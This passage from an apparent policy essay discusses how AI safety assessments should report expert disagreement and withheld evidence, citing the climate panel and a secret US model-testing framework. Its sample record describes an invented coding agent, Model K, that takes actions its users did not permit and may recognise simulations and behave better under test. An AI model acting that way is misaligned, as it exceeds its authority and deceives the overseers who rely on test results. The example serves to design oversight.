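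The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses no such scale. It describes disagreements, such as the one over how likely people are to lose control of AI systems, in ordinary sentences. These can explain why experts differ, which a rating cannot do, but a phrase like "some experts" could mean three people or half the field.

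The climate panel's scale makes findings easier to compare, but the combined rating loses information. "Medium confidence" can mean there is little evidence and everyone reads it the same way, or plenty of evidence that people read differently. A government setting a safety goal would want to fund more research in the first case, but in the second it would do better to ask the two sides which inference they dispute. The panel can avoid this problem by printing the ratings for evidence and agreement separately, as METR does in its tables.

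Consensus can also leave out whatever people could not agree on. In 2007 the climate panel projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the panel found no basis for a figure in the published research. The panel stated this openly, but anyone who quoted only the range left out one of the most worrying possibilities. An AI risk rating that covers only the dangers with good tests would mislead in the same way.

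Dissent from a neighbouring field is also easy to miss. Feakins and colleagues point out that the International AI Safety Report had earlier cited a suggestion that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that a system is dangerous, alongside each safety case. Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered risk cases and rejected them. The suggestion may still be a good one for AI, but readers should have known that safety engineers had tried to settle the question before.

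### When the standard itself is secret

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the American government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished a framework for testing the models by the beginning of August. In September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, it had still not published the framework or said when it might. Taking part is voluntary, and neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or reveal which companies took part.

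Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive". Outsiders could not tell from this what the government had tested, whether the model had done well or what would count as doing well. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release the framework, partly so that the public could see how the government interprets the law.

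Some secrecy is reasonable, because published test questions could help attackers and companies could train their models on them. These reasons apply much less to the list of dangers covered, the standard a model has to meet or the names of the models tested. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer with confidential evidence disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. The government could do the same. For example, it could announce that it had tested a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and say whether the model met the standard, while an independent auditor read the rest. Readers of METR's March review could not see the five passages that Anthropic had removed, but they knew where each had been, why it was removed, and that METR thought the missing passages had little influence on its conclusions.

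### A sample record

The record below is for an invented dispute about a coding agent called Model K. An unauthorised action is one that the user's instructions did not permit. The company and an outside evaluator both accept a limit of one unauthorised action per 1,000 tasks, but they disagree about whether Model K meets it, which a study could settle. They have agreed to check 20,000 real tasks, so the limit is 20 unauthorised actions. If the evaluator finds 11 or fewer, the whole 95% interval is below the limit, and if the evaluator finds 30 or more, the whole interval is above it. The company's simulations predict about 4 and the evaluator's sample predicts about 50, so the study has a good chance of showing who is right.

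| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In real use, Model K takes an unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. |
| Evidence for | 2 unauthorised actions in 10,000 simulated tasks (0.02%; 95% interval 0.002% to 0.07%). |
| Evidence against | 5 unauthorised actions in 2,000 randomly chosen tasks from the company's own staff (0.25%; 95% interval 0.08% to 0.58%). |
| Inference in dispute | Whether the rate in simulations also holds in real use. The evaluator suspects that the model recognises simulations. The company thinks five cases are too few to outweigh 10,000 tests. |
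| Who holds which view | The company's testing team and three of its four safety reviewers accept the claim. The fourth reviewer and the evaluator, whom a charity pays, reject it. |
| What would settle it | The evaluator checks 20,000 randomly chosen real tasks by 1 June. With 11 or fewer unauthorised actions the claim stands, and with 30 or more it fails. Anything in between leaves it open. |
| Goal until then | A person approves every action that affects anything outside the project's own files. If the study is late or leaves the claim open, this rule stays in force. |
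| Withheld | Logs of the five real cases, which contain trade secrets. The evaluator has read them and accepts the reason, but considers them material because readers cannot judge how serious the cases were. |
| Changes | 3 March: first version. 20 March: the company argued that the user had permitted one of the five actions. The evaluator disagreed, so the count remains five, with the objection noted here. Both versions are public. |
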